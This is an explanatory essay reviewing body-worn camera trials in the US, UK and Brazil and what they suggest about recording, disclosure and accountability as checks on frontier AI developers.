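# What Body Camera Trials Reveal About Transparency as a Check on Powerful AI Developers

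## How recording is supposed to restrain people with power

A body-worn camera is a small camera on a police officer's uniform that records video and sound. In little more than a decade, these cameras went from a novelty to ordinary police equipment in the United States and Britain, largely because people expected officers to treat the public better while being recorded. The more general question is whether a person or organisation with power over others behaves better when somebody keeps a record of what they do. Police cameras are a good place to look for an answer because researchers have studied them so heavily. Lum, Stoltz and colleagues (2019), in *Research on body-worn cameras*, counted 70 empirical studies by June 2018.

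American interest in body cameras surged after August 2014, when a police officer in Ferguson, Missouri, shot and killed Michael Brown, who was Black and unarmed. Protests followed, and the Obama administration announced $75 million to help equip up to 50,000 officers over three years. By 2016 nearly half of the country's law enforcement agencies had a camera programme, according to *The Past, Present, and Future of Police Body Cameras*, a history from the think tank R Street. Most agencies did not wait for evidence before adopting cameras. A 2014 review found only five completed evaluations, at a time when almost a third of agencies already used them.

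Buyers of body cameras also wanted different things. A British research briefing (INTERACT, 2025) lists gathering evidence for court, settling complaints, calming aggressive members of the public and getting officers to follow procedure. Lum and colleagues observe that officers and citizens both seem to believe the camera will protect them from each other.

People now have a similar hope for frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Much of these companies' important conduct happens in-house, where they test unreleased models, let their own staff use them, and decide whether a safety problem should delay a release. Outsiders learn about most of this from the companies themselves. This has led to demands that developers keep records and publish part of them, which some lawmakers have begun to write into rules. The comparison with policing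 is loose, since a camera films one officer's encounter and a company's conduct is spread over many people and machines. But both kinds of recording rely on people behaving better because they expect someone to know what they did, and this can fail in the same places.

### Four ways a camera might change behaviour

The most familiar explanation is that people fear being caught. Deterrence theory, which dates from the eighteenth century, holds that people break rules less when they think detection is likely and the penalty is worth avoiding. Ariel, Farrar and Sutherland (2014) relied heavily on this theory in *The Effect of Police Body-Worn Cameras on Use of Force*, which reports the first randomised trial of the cameras, in Rialto, California. A pooled analysis of 35 studies of speed cameras had found cuts of up to 65% in the share of vehicles speeding. Fixed surveillance cameras had a weaker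 effect. Across 44 studies, crime fell by 16%, mostly because of reductions in car parks, with little sign of an effect on violence. Ariel and his co-authors attributed the weaker result to the fact that someone under a street camera may doubt that anyone will identify them. They thought a body camera, being close and visible, could "almost guarantee apprehension" for bad behaviour that it records.

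That last step is questionable because body camera footage may sit unwatched on a server, whereas a speed camera typically belongs to a system that routinely turns recorded offences into fines.

Self-awareness is a separate mechanism from deterrence, though writers often conflate the two. People who feel watched tend to follow social norms even when they expect no penalty, and in some experiments a picture of a pair of eyes is enough to have this effect. If cameras work this way, the officer must have the camera in mind at the time, but nobody has to watch the footage. In a University of Cambridge account of the Rialto trial, Barak Ariel applied this reasoning to the case of Eric Garner, who died at the hands of New York police in 2014 while a bystander filmed. Ariel argued that the bystander's video could not have restrained the officers, because they were unaware of it and had given no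 warning that anyone was filming.

Recording can lose its restraining effect because people get used to being watched. In *Body-Worn Cameras and Adjudication of Citizen Complaints of Police Misconduct*, Çubukçu, Sahin and colleagues (2021) point to studies in which psychologists put cameras in family homes. Parents soon stopped noticing the cameras and went back to treating their children as they usually did, including in ways outsiders would call harsh. An officer who wears a camera on every shift has at least as much opportunity to forget it.

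The camera may also affect the suspect. If a suspect notices it and calms down, the officer has less reason to use force (in this literature, roughly, physical force beyond ordinary handcuffing). Use of force could therefore fall without any change in the officer, and Ariel and colleagues concede that they cannot separate the camera's effect on suspects from its effect on officers in their Rialto data.

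Direct evidence for this calming effect is thin. White, Todak and Gaub (2017), in *Assessing citizen perceptions of body-worn cameras after encounters with police*, telephoned people in Spokane, Washington, whom officers had recently recorded. Of 249 respondents, 70 had noticed the camera and 7 said it had made them more cooperative. Only about 28% of the people they tried to reach took part, and people may misjudge their own conduct, but so few reported an effect that correcting for either problem would probably still not support the theory. Spokane officers did not have to announce the camera, which helps explain why so few people noticed it.

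Patterson used observers instead of a survey in *Is There a Civilizing Effect on Citizens?*. For a camera to calm someone, it must be running, and the person must already be agitated, know about the camera, and be in a fit state to take that in. Two of the 166 encounters observed in Tempe, Arizona (1.2%) met all of these conditions.

*Behind the yellow sticker* (Assaraf, Mouro and colleagues, 2025) tested more obvious cameras in Miami Beach, where police units were randomly assigned either plain cameras or cameras with bright yellow stickers and a "VIDEO & AUDIO" logo. The units with stickers used force at a higher rate, especially in encounters that officers had started themselves. This is evidence against the idea that awareness of a camera is calming by itself, but not against having officers explain the camera aloud, since neither group had to mention it.

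The remaining mechanism is better evidence afterwards, which can work even if nobody behaves differently during the encounter. A complaint against an officer often comes down to one person's word against another's. In Chicago, Çubukçu and colleagues examined 2,117 complaints to see how often investigators "sustained" them, meaning that they found enough evidence of misconduct to justify discipline. Investigators sustained 15.4% of complaints without cameras, and cameras raised that rate by 9.9 percentage points, or nearly two-thirds.

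Complaints usually fall when officers wear cameras, but the reason is hard to determine because footage can also clear officers. Officers may behave better, or people may drop false complaints. People may also drop sound complaints after an officer shows them the video and talks them out of complaining; Lum and colleagues cite two studies that observed such exchanges.

### The chain from misconduct to penalty

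Deterrence needs more than a running camera. Somebody has to see the recording, and that person has to be able and willing to do something about it. The probability that a given act of misconduct leads to a penalty by way of the record is therefore a product:

P(sanction) = P(recorded) × P(seen by someone able to act) × P(acted on)

The middle term is the chance that a suitable person sees the misconduct if a recording exists, and the last is the chance that this person acts if they see it.

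Suppose, to use invented figures, that cameras capture 95% of misconduct, someone able to act sees 5% of what they capture, and that person acts on 30% of what they see. The chance that misconduct leads to action is then 0.95 × 0.05 × 0.3, or about 1.4%. If officers can switch their cameras off, so that only half of misconduct is recorded, the chance falls to about 0.75%. If cameras capture 95% but reviewers look at half of the records instead of 5%, it rises to about 14%.

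Raising any of the terms by the same proportion has the same effect, so the terms with the most room to rise offer the largest gains. Moving from 95% recording to 100% would raise the original 1.4% risk only to 1.5%. Money spent on more reliable cameras would therefore be nearly wasted, while money spent on reviewers could raise the risk tenfold.

Early theory about body cameras focused mostly on recording. *Increases in police use of force in the presence of body-worn cameras* (Ariel, Sutherland and colleagues, 2016) lists four conditions for a deterrent effect: the officer wears the camera, turns it on, uses it during the encounter, and the suspect knows about it. None of them concerns what happens to the footage afterward, and according to R Street, agencies usually review it only after a complaint or when a case is heading for trial.

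The formula's simplifications can make its estimate too low or too high. Reviewers seldom choose footage at random. Complaints direct them to the worst incidents, so a force that watches 1% of its footage may well see more than 1% of its recorded misconduct, though it will tend to miss whatever victims do not report. An off switch has the opposite effect, because officers are most likely to leave unrecorded the moments they would rather hide. The terms can also affect each other. Reviewers who suddenly face ten times as many files may act on a smaller share of what they find, in which case 14% is too optimistic an estimate.

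Deterrence also depends on the size of the penalty and the officer's own estimate of the risk. New cameras might frighten officers for a few months, until they notice that no one is penalized. The formula covers only penalties that result from the recording. It leaves out witnesses, who were already a check before cameras were introduced, and self-awareness, which could restrain an officer even if the true probability of a penalty were zero.

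### How researchers test for an effect

Comparing a police force before and after it buys cameras is a poor test of their effect, because forces often buy them after a scandal, when they are also changing their training or their chief. A randomised controlled trial avoids this problem by assigning the cameras at random, so any other differences between the two groups should be due to chance. In Rialto, Ariel and colleagues randomised 988 shifts over a year, 489 with cameras and 499 without. Officers reported 8 incidents of force on the camera shifts and 17 on the others. The rate was about twice as high without cameras, but there were only 25 incidents in total. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio ran from 0.91 to 4.78, which just includes 1, the value that would mean cameras made no difference.

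Officers who receive a camera do not always use it. Excluding those who leave it off could make the comparison unfair, because the ones who comply may be more careful officers anyway. Researchers therefore usually estimate the intention-to-treat effect, which is the effect of being assigned a camera whether or not the officer used it as instructed. Hedberg, Katz and Choate, in *Body Worn Cameras and Citizen Interactions*, began with this estimate in Phoenix, Arizona, where officers failed to record more than two-thirds of the encounters that policy required them to. In a hypothetical department where a camera halves the use of force when it is on, but officers turn it on in only a third of encounters, force falls by about a sixth. A police chief deciding whether to buy cameras needs to know that overall reduction, but the effect of a camera that is on is more relevant to whether recording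 can restrain anybody at all.

Spillover, the influence of a measure on the comparison group, hides part of the measure's effect. The same 54 Rialto officers worked shifts with and without cameras, so they could carry habits from one to the other. Complaints in the whole city fell from 24 in the year before the trial to 3 during it, two from camera shifts and one from the others. Ariel and colleagues suspect that the officers had learned better conduct on camera and kept it up without one. That may be right, but the fall doesn't establish it, because complaints could also have fallen on both kinds of shift if something else in Rialto had changed, and the chief was personally running the experiment. *A randomized control trial evaluating the effects of police body-worn cameras*, by Yokum, Ravishankar and Coppock, reduced the problem in Washington, DC, by assigning cameras to officers instead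 of shifts, though officers with and without cameras still answered some calls together.

Without a randomised trial, researchers can use difference-in-differences, which compares the change over time in places that adopted a measure with the change in places that had not. Suppose investigators sustain 15% of complaints in every district one year, and a year later they sustain 27% in districts with cameras and 17% in the rest. The two-point rise in the districts without cameras presumably reflects a citywide change, so the method attributes the other ten points to the cameras. The Chicago estimate uses this method, because the city's 22 police districts received cameras at different dates between June 2016 and December 2017 and those still waiting could serve as the comparison. The method assumes parallel trends, meaning that the districts would have changed by similar amounts without cameras.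 Çubukçu and colleagues looked for divergence in the quarters before each district's start date and found none, which supports the assumption but does not prove it.

### Recording, disclosure and accountability

People use "transparency" to mean recording, disclosure or accountability, which can exist separately. Recording means that a record of the conduct exists. Disclosure means that someone other than the people recorded and the organisation that holds the record can see it. Accountability means that someone with power over the people recorded judges what they did and can impose consequences.

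Recording without disclosure is common because the police normally hold their own footage and can often decide whether to release it. Çubukçu and colleagues cite reporting that New York's police department withheld video from the city's civilian complaint board in at least a couple of cases, although the law required the department to cooperate with the board. Critics have also accused departments of publishing the clips that support their own account and withholding the rest. Some states have responded by making disclosure mandatory. A 2020 Colorado law, for example, requires full disclosure within 21 days of a police shooting.

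Disclosure does not guarantee accountability either. In 1991 a man on a balcony filmed Los Angeles police officers beating Rodney King, and television stations showed the tape repeatedly. The officers were still acquitted, which set off riots. Discipline also does not depend on the public seeing the film. In Chicago, civilian investigators can open the footage directly, and officers can lose their jobs if a complaint is sustained.

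The same distinctions apply to an AI developer's logs and documents. One company could keep a complete record of what its models do and show it to nobody outside. Another could publish a long safety report that no regulator has the power to act on. Both could fairly call themselves more transparent than before, but their staff would have little new reason to fear a penalty.

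## What randomised trials of police body cameras found

The first randomised trial of body cameras suggested that they halve police use of force. The two largest trials that followed found no average reduction, while a later one in Brazil found a larger reduction than the first. The trials took place in very different police departments, which may explain part of the disagreement. Differences in how researchers assigned cameras and counted uses of force explain much of the rest.

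### Rialto and the attempt to repeat it

Ariel and colleagues ran the first trial, in Rialto, California, in 2012 and 2013. They randomised shifts rather than officers because only 54 officers worked front-line patrols, and two groups of 27 would have been too small to detect anything but a very large effect. On camera shifts, officers had to record every encounter with the public, except those involving sexual assaults of minors or police informants, and had to tell people they were being recorded. The researchers counted any force beyond a basic hold, such as the use of pepper spray, a baton or a Taser.

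The 8 incidents on camera shifts and 17 on the others are too few to support a firm conclusion. A fair coin tossed 25 times would split at least that unevenly about 11% of the time. Whether the gap is statistically significant depends on the calculation. The confidence interval for the ratio narrowly includes no effect. But when the researchers divided incidents by contacts with the public, they found a statistically significant difference, with 0.33 incidents per 1,000 contacts on camera shifts and 0.78 on the others. CrimeSolutions, a US Department of Justice website that rates crime programmes, lists the difference as significant.

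Force in Rialto also fell over time, by much more than the difference between shifts with and without cameras. Officers used force 65 to 70 times a year before the trial and 25 times during it. Even on shifts without cameras, force halved, from the about 34 incidents expected at the previous year's rate to 17. Ariel and colleagues think officers carried good habits over from their camera shifts, which would mean that comparing the shifts understates the cameras' effect. But they accept that officers may have acted differently because they knew they were in an experiment, or may have reported less of the force they used.

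The fall in complaints of about 90% from the previous year is even weaker evidence, because complaints had already dropped from 51 to 24 before any officer wore a camera.

*Wearing body cameras increases assaults against officers* (Ariel, Sutherland and colleagues, 2016) repeated the design on a much larger scale, combining ten trials from eight police forces, with 2,122 officers and 4,915 shifts. Officers had to keep the camera on for the whole shift, apart from a few agreed exceptions, and tell people about it. Across the ten trials, officers used force 785 times on shifts with cameras and 761 times on shifts without them.

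The standardised difference, which measures the gap in units of the usual spread between shifts, was 0.021, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.089 to 0.130. Effects under 0.2 are conventionally considered very small, but that can mislead when the outcome is rare. In Rialto, officers used force less than half as often on shifts with cameras as on shifts without them, yet the standardised difference was only 0.14. Officers at the ten sites used force more often than those in Rialto, so the two figures are not exactly comparable. Still, a true effect near the favourable end of the ten-site interval could be a reduction that a police chief would want.

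The average also hides a lot of disagreement between the sites:

| Site | Shifts | Incidents of force, camera shifts | Incidents of force, other shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 134 | 25 | 53 |
| D | 134 | 31 | 53 |
| H | 734 | 20 | 34 |
| F | 784 | 363 | 363 |
| A | 462 | 79 | 75 |
| I | 180 | 32 | 28 |
| E | 462 | 111 | 88 |
| C | 462 | 33 | 23 |
| J | 675 | 53 | 26 |
| K | 888 | 38 | 18 |

Each site had nearly equal numbers of camera and other shifts, so the counts are roughly comparable. Officers used force half as often on camera shifts as on other shifts at site B, and twice as often at sites J and K. Some of the variation in results is chance, because the counts are small, but Ariel and colleagues attribute about half of it to real differences between sites. They later linked those differences to whether officers obeyed the instruction to keep recording. Police forces also define use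 of force differently, but this is less likely to explain the variation, because each comparison is between shifts at the same site under the same definition.

The finding in the paper's title is fragile. Officers reported 25 assaults on themselves per 1,000 arrests on camera shifts and 22 on other shifts. The increase came from the two smallest sites, B and D, where officers reported seven assaults on camera shifts and one on other shifts. Without them, the increase is no longer statistically significant. Officers may also be more willing to report an assault when they have video of it.

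### The null result in Washington, DC

In Washington, Yokum and colleagues randomised 2,224 officers instead of shifts, assigning cameras to 1,189 of them. In most districts they paired officers with similar backgrounds, then gave a camera to one of each pair. They published their analysis plan before they had the results, and two teams ran the analysis independently. The main comparison covers 1,922 officers in the city's seven police districts over about seven months, with outcomes scaled up to yearly rates.

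Officers with cameras used force slightly more often. The difference was 74 incidents per 1,000 officers per year, with a standard error of 87. The standard error measures how far an estimate typically strays by chance, and going 1.96 standard errors in each direction gives the 95% confidence interval:

73.6 ± 1.96 × 87.0 = −97 to +244

*Supplementary Materials* (Yokum, Ravishankar and Coppock, 2019) puts the rate for officers without cameras at 807 incidents per 1,000 officers per year, so the result is consistent with anything from 12% less force to 30% more. When the researchers adjusted for each officer's sex, race, length of service and previous use of force, the estimate rose to 133 and the range became 4% less to 37% more. If cameras had halved reported force in Washington, as they seemed to in Rialto, this trial would almost certainly have shown it.

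The Washington trial is much less informative about serious force, such as shootings, broken bones and blows to the head with a weapon. These made up only 36 of the 807 incidents, and the interval for the cameras' effect runs from a 38% fall to more than a doubling, so the trial is weak evidence on whether cameras prevent police shootings.

The main analysis also showed no significant effect on any of the other outcomes, including complaints, arrests for disorderly conduct, officers' injuries and prosecutions. Yokum and colleagues then tried a range of alternative statistical models, in which a few outcomes reached significance. They advised readers to distrust these results, because publishing them alone would have been "p-hacking", the practice of trying analyses until one gives a significant result.

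In *Evaluating the Effects of Police Body-Worn Cameras*, Yokum, Ravishankar and Coppock (2017) considered several explanations for the null result. The simplest is that cameras do not change behaviour, perhaps because officers stop noticing them or because other things matter more in tense encounters. If officers had gradually got used to the cameras, there should have been an early reduction that wore off. They looked for one and found no significant difference between the groups even in the first 90 days.

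Washington's police may also have had less room to improve. In the late 1990s a federal investigation found a pattern of excessive force, and in 2001 the city agreed to reforms that the Justice Department oversaw until 2008. The city's police also have unusual experience with protests and large public events. Yokum and colleagues point out, however, that the seven districts started with quite different rates of force and complaints, and that none showed a significant effect. This only partly answers the concern, because the districts share the same leadership, training and history of reform, and each is a small experiment by itself.

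Another possibility is that officers already expected someone to film them. Washington has many fixed cameras, and bystanders regularly record the police on their phones, so one more camera might add little. The researchers tested this by looking at force at night, when fewer other cameras can record what happens, and again found no effect. But the night-time estimate is consistent with anything from 34% less force to 20% more, so they could easily have missed a reduction of a quarter.

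Officers might also have left their cameras off. Washington's policy required officers to start recording when they received a call or began an action on their own initiative. Those with cameras uploaded an average of 665 videos a year, and on 98% of days in 2016 there were at least as many videos as calls attended by an officer with a camera. This comparison is imprecise because two officers filming the same call produce two videos, which can offset a call that nobody filmed. It makes widespread refusal to record unlikely, but it cannot show whether officers left their cameras off at the moments that mattered most.

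### A large fall in Brazil

The most favourable result comes from Santa Catarina, a state in southern Brazil. Barbosa, Fetzer and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Technology*, randomly assigned cameras to 150 of 445 officers in five police precincts for about three months in 2018. They compared dispatches rather than officers, and counted a dispatch as a camera dispatch if at least one officer on it had been assigned a camera, even if nobody recorded. Dispatch operators did not know who had cameras, so they could not steer those officers towards easier calls.

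Officers used force in 0.69% of dispatches without a camera and 0.26% of those with one, a 61% reduction. The cameras did not seem to make officers avoid work. Patrols with cameras started as many interactions on their own initiative as patrols without them, took as long to reach calls, and went to areas with similar records of violence.

The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. The percentages imply that only about 60 of the 13,274 dispatches in the sample involved force. The 95% interval for the reduction runs from 0.12 to 0.73 percentage points, so force could have fallen by as little as a sixth. Officers also recorded just 24% of camera dispatches. Many of the rest probably involved no contact with the public, and officers may have been more careful to record the tense ones. But if a camera restrains people only while it is running, a 61% fall is surprisingly large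 for so little recording. Either wearing the camera was enough to change behaviour, or the estimate is too high.

There are reasons to expect a bigger effect in Santa Catarina than in Washington. Barbosa and colleagues measured hostile encounters with an index that combines force with arrests and charges of resisting police. They found that the reduction was nearly five times larger in areas where officers had previously used more force. Supervisors also reviewed videos proactively and used them to assess operations, and officers knew this. Under deterrence theory, cameras should work better when someone is likely to watch the footage, but the trial did not vary the amount of review, so it cannot show that review made the difference.

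The effect appeared mainly when a junior officer wore the camera and on calls that dispatchers had classed as low risk. Members of the public could see the camera equally well whoever wore it, so Barbosa and colleagues take the difference by rank as a sign that the cameras changed officers' behaviour and not only suspects'. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the difference between junior and senior officers was not statistically significant.

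### How much spillover can explain

Barbosa and colleagues think that earlier trials missed a real effect because of spillover, for example when an officer without a camera answers a call alongside one with a camera. To show this, they reanalysed their own data using other researchers' methods. When they compared officers, the estimated fall shrank from 61% to 26.5%. When they compared days with cameras against days without them, which resembles the Rialto design, it shrank to about 16% and was not statistically significant.

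It is possible to work out how much dilution to expect. Suppose a camera cuts force by a proportion *x* on any call where one is present, and a share *s* of the calls that comparison officers attend also have a camera officer. Then the measured gap between the two groups is:

gap = 1 − (1 − x) / (1 − s·x)

In Santa Catarina, a third of officers had cameras and officers most often worked in pairs, so *s* was about a third. With *x* at 61%, the gap should be about 51%, nearly twice what the reanalysis found. About 58% of dispatches on ordinary days had a camera, so force should have been about 36% lower on those days than on days without cameras, but it was only 16% lower. Dilution accounts for only part of the shrinkage. The rest is probably noise, since there were few incidents and only 24 days without cameras. Noise could equally have inflated the original 61%.

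The same formula gives a rough estimate of how large an effect spillover could have hidden in Washington. About a third of calls there involved only officers with cameras, a third involved only officers without them, and a third involved both. Comparison officers therefore had a camera present at roughly half their calls. A true reduction in force of 61% would still have shown up as a 44% gap between the groups, far outside the interval that Yokum and colleagues reported. Even the most favourable end of that interval, 12% less force, corresponds to a true reduction of only about 21%.

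This calculation covers calls that officers attend together. It leaves out the spillover that Ariel and colleagues proposed in Rialto, in which officers keep the better habits they learn on camera, or cameras change the norms of a whole department. The evidence from later trials is mostly against it. In Santa Catarina, the researchers chose two days a week at random on which nobody collected a camera, and on those days the difference in force disappeared. In Washington, force did not noticeably drop in either group after the cameras arrived, although it should have if they had improved the whole department. This before-and-after comparison has the usual weaknesses, but a large department-wide improvement would be hard to miss.

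### Force that officers report themselves

All of these trials count force mainly from officers' own reports. Earlier research cited by Ariel and colleagues suggests that officers use force about twice as often as official reports show, and that minor force is the most likely to go unreported. Officers wearing cameras have a reason to report it, because the footage could expose the omission. Cameras could therefore increase reported force while reducing actual force.

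In a hypothetical case, officers without cameras report half of the force they use. If cameras cut real force by 20% and raise the share reported to 68%, reported force rises by about 9%. The increase in Washington was the same size, so changes in reporting could in principle have hidden a worthwhile benefit there.

Yokum and colleagues acknowledged this problem before they had any results. They reasoned that better reporting would mainly add minor incidents to the record, while a real improvement in conduct should reduce serious ones, which are harder to leave out. The trial's estimates showed increases in both. This is only weak evidence against the idea that the cameras prevented a lot of violence, because the trial measured serious force poorly.

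The Brazilian trial provides direct evidence that cameras improve reporting. Officers with cameras omitted the nature of the incident from their reports less often, and they recorded domestic violence on about 2.8% of dispatches, compared with 1.6% without them. Barbosa and colleagues argue that if cameras also improved the reporting of force, their 61% is an underestimate. That is right if cameras only increase reporting. The cleanest solution is to measure violence without relying on police reports, which researchers in São Paulo were later able to do.

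### Force per what?

Researchers also have to choose how to calculate the rate of force. At the ten sites, Ariel and colleagues measured force per arrest, because the police agencies differed so much in size. But cameras may change how many arrests officers make. An officer worried about criticism might let a minor offender go, and another might make an arrest to avoid looking lax on video. If cameras lead officers to skip the easy arrests, force per arrest rises even if officers use no more force than before.

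Officers at the ten sites made 7,700 arrests on camera shifts and 7,977 on the others. Camera shifts had 3% more force incidents in total and 7% more per arrest, so more than half of the per-arrest increase comes from the smaller number of arrests. Assaults on officers were 11% higher in total and 15% higher per arrest, so the number of arrests explains only about a quarter of that per-arrest increase.

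Yokum and colleagues avoided this in Washington by counting all the force each officer used in a year. They chose not to calculate the share of encounters that involved force, because cameras could affect the number of encounters. But a yearly total combines how often officers confront people with how they treat them. CrimeSolutions' *Body-worn Cameras* page rates one Australian programme as effective at increasing field interviews, in which officers stop and question people, and as having negative effects on use of force. More stops create more chances for a struggle, so officers could have used more force overall without treating anyone worse.

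The choice matters less in Santa Catarina. Around 92% of dispatches there began with an emergency call, so officers had little control over how many they attended.

### Complaints as a measure of conduct

Complaints come from the public, so they are a useful check on what officers report. But most people who have a bad experience with the police never complain, and cameras can reduce complaints without changing how officers behave, by discouraging both false and valid ones. Ariel and colleagues treat a drop in complaints as a sign of greater satisfaction, but they admit that fear or cynicism about reporting can also cause one.

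The large falls also tend to appear only in comparisons over time. In Rialto, and in the trial across several police forces reported in *Contagious Accountability* (Ariel, Sutherland and colleagues, 2016), complaints fell after the cameras arrived but did not differ detectably between officers or shifts with and without them. The researchers' explanation is that better behaviour spread from one group to the other. This is hard to distinguish from the effect of a change in the complaints system at the same time, or from ordinary fluctuation after a bad year.

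The Washington trial found no sign of such a fall. Officers without cameras received 280 complaints per 1,000 officers per year, and those with cameras received 57 more, with an interval from 8% fewer to 49% more. Cameras also didn't detectably reduce the number of complaints that investigators closed for lack of facts, where video should help most. But that estimate is too imprecise to contradict the improvement in Chicago, since it allows for anything from a fall of nearly three-quarters to a rise of 40%.

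### What the trials show together

A randomised trial in the Las Vegas police department came out differently from Washington's. *The Benefits of Body-Worn Cameras*, by Braga, Coldren and colleagues, reports on the trial, and Barbosa and colleagues count the resulting research among the studies in which cameras reduced force. Readers could conclude that cameras work well or the opposite, depending on whether they picked only Rialto, Las Vegas and Santa Catarina or only Washington and the ten sites.

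Systematic reviews are supposed to prevent this kind of selection. In 2020 Cynthia Lum, Christopher Koper and colleagues reviewed 30 studies for the Campbell Collaboration, which specialises in reviews of social policy, and found no consistent effect on use of force. In a 2021 review, Morgan Williams and colleagues could not establish a clear effect on force either, but they estimated that cameras produce benefits worth 4.95 times their cost.

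These two positions are more compatible than they look, because a significance test checks whether the evidence rules out zero effect, while a cost-benefit calculation uses the best estimate even if zero remains possible. Violence is costly enough that a small reduction could pay for the cameras, but small reductions are very hard to detect. As a rule of thumb, a trial has a four-in-five chance of detecting an effect about 2.8 times its standard error. In the Washington trial, that is 244 incidents per 1,000 officers, or 30% of the normal rate. Yokum and colleagues describe their trial as large enough to detect small effects. This is true in standardised units, but a police chief would not consider a 30% change small.

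Issuing cameras alone probably does not halve the use of force in a large American department like Washington's. A reduction of 5% or 10% is still possible there, since neither the Washington trial nor the ten-site average could reliably distinguish an effect that small from no effect. Cameras may reduce force more where officers already use more unnecessary force and supervisors watch the footage, but the evidence for this comes largely from one short trial with about 60 incidents.

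The same caution applies to the cost-benefit figures. Ariel and colleagues estimate that benefits in Rialto were about four times costs, and Barbosa and colleagues estimate that each unit of public money spent in Santa Catarina yields 9.26 units of benefit. Both calculations assume that the cameras caused the measured improvements. If the true effect on force is close to zero, as the ten-site average suggests, most of the benefit in the Santa Catarina calculation disappears, and the case for buying cameras depends on the footage's value as evidence.

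## What happens when officers choose when to record

Most police cameras let the officer decide when to start and stop recording. Researchers call this activation discretion, and many think it explains why the trials had different results. Ariel and colleagues proposed this explanation after their ten trials, in which police use of force fell sharply at some sites and doubled at others, while the average barely changed.

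### Ten sites sorted by compliance

On camera shifts, officers were supposed to record from the moment they got out of the car until the situation had calmed down or the suspect was in custody. On other shifts, they were not supposed to carry a camera. Some police forces openly let officers decide for themselves. Ariel and colleagues looked for other breaches in the data that cameras log automatically. They counted a breach if a camera shift had no footage or if any other shift had at least a minute of it.

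This produced three groups:

| Did officers choose when to record? | Sites | Officers | Force incidents, camera shifts | Force incidents, other shifts | Reported change in rate of force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | B, D, H | 160 | 76 | 140 | 37% lower |
| Yes, on camera shifts only | I, J, K | 315 | 123 | 72 | 71% higher |
| Yes, on both kinds of shift | A, C, E, F | 1,647 | 586 | 549 | No difference |

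The raw counts for the strict group fell further, by 46%, presumably because Ariel and colleagues measured force per arrest. The last group provides little evidence about the effect of cameras, because officers there could use them on both kinds of shift, which made the two conditions similar. The finding therefore depends on the other six sites, which had 475 of the 2,122 officers.

Each site randomly assigned cameras to shifts, so the comparison between shifts within a site is fair, but nobody randomised whether officers followed the recording rule. A force that makes its officers follow the rule may also have stricter supervisors or better training, and either could make cameras work better there. Causation could also run the other way, if forces relaxed the rule because their officers were having more violent encounters.

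The strict group is also small and unusual. Sites B and D had only 23 and 22 officers and 134 shifts each, yet they accounted for three-quarters of the group's incidents. Their figures for population and officer hours are identical, so they were probably two trials in the same police force. Their officers reported more than one use of force for every four arrests, compared with about one for every fifty at site H, so the sites probably defined force differently or did different kinds of police work. At site H alone, a split at least as uneven as 20 to 34 would occur by chance about 8% of the time.

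On the other hand, the three strict sites had the three largest falls in force of the ten. If compliance were irrelevant, that would happen one time in 120, or one in 36 if B and D count as one site. Ariel and colleagues also chose this comparison and its criteria in advance, which left them less room to search for a striking result. The analysis suggests that discretion changes the cameras' effect on force but cannot prove it, because anything else the strict sites had in common could produce the same pattern.

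It is harder to explain why force would rise when officers choose when to record. Ariel and colleagues call the mechanism unclear, but suggest that officers may switch the camera on when an encounter is already turning violent, or that switching it on during an argument may make the suspect angrier.

The first guess would explain why recorded encounters look violent, but it does not explain the 71% rise. That figure counts all force officers reported on camera shifts, recorded or not, and officers should have met about as many violent people on those shifts as on the others. Selective recording could still raise the *reported* total if video makes officers report force more fully. The second guess would mean that cameras increased actual violence. The trials collected no data that could distinguish between these explanations. The rise comes from sites J and K, with little change at site I.

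### Less policing in Rocinha

*Warriors and Vigilantes as Police Officers* (Magaloni, Melo and Robles, 2023) reports on a trial in which most officers ignored the recording rule. The trial ran from December 2015 to November 2016 in Rocinha, a favela (informal settlement) of about 120,000 people in Rio de Janeiro. Residents' relations with the police were terrible. In 2013, a scandal over the torture and killing of a bricklayer, Amarildo de Souza, had implicated the local police commander. Security cameras showed de Souza entering a police building, and the commander claimed that de Souza had left through a door where the camera was broken. Of the residents the researchers surveyed, 61% said they feared that the police would kill them.

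The researchers randomly assigned cameras to whole shifts, so usually everyone in a patrol unit had one or nobody did. They say the trial covered more than 8,500 shifts, though their main tables include 11,386. Most officers with cameras had to record every interaction with the public, but they did not record about half of the encounters they logged. The average camera ran for 1.4 minutes per hour.

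Assigning cameras nevertheless had large effects. Stop-and-searches and similar encounters that officers began fell by 39%, responses to calls from the operations centre fell by 43%, and responses to people who asked for help in the street fell by 60%. These estimates are imprecise because officers logged at most a few hundred incidents of each kind. The standard errors imply 95% intervals of about 4% to 61% for stops, 3% to 67% for dispatched calls and 10% to 82% for street requests.

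Researchers call this de-policing, meaning that officers do less work, including useful work, because someone is watching them. Fewer stops may have been good in Rocinha, where residents described officers slapping them and pulling their hair during searches. Ignoring people who ask for help is much harder to defend. De-policing can also make cameras look more effective than they are, since fewer encounters mean fewer uses of force even if officers treat people as they did before.

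Magaloni and colleagues offer two explanations for why a camera that is switched off would have this effect. The main one is that the duty to record applied to each encounter, so an officer who wanted no video could avoid encounters. One officer told them that "nobody is obligated to generate proof against themselves". The other is psychological, because officers believed that the police high command had picked Rocinha for closer scrutiny. But officers without cameras worked in Rocinha too, so this explains the difference between shifts only if those wearing a camera that day felt that scrutiny more strongly.

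Magaloni and colleagues support the avoidance theory by pointing out that the drop in total incidents and dispatched calls disappeared on shifts where officers did record. This is weak evidence, because officers have more to record on busy shifts and nothing to record if they spend the night in a parked car.

Foot patrols, which largely decide for themselves whom to approach, became much less active with cameras. Tactical units showed no such drop. Their commander sends them on specific operations, so they have fewer opportunities to avoid work.

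Some of the measured fall in activity may also have come from officers logging fewer of the incidents they handled. Magaloni and colleagues measured activity from the incidents that officers logged, and from May 2016 the police command explicitly required a recording of every logged incident. An officer who broke up a fight without filming it could avoid trouble by leaving the fight out of the log. The researchers acknowledge that they could not measure unlogged encounters. Dispatched calls would be harder to hide because the operations centre presumably knew about them, so underreporting probably doesn't explain the whole effect.

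Cameras also seemed to affect supervisors, but in the opposite direction. From February to July, Magaloni and colleagues gave supervisors cameras in randomly chosen weeks. In those weeks the chance that a patrol shift logged an incident rose from about 1% to 4%, and they report that camera use rose too. They think supervisors who wore cameras felt more pressure to supervise properly. That is plausible, but the unit had only two supervisors, so the result may reflect those two people, or what happened in those weeks, more than supervision in general.

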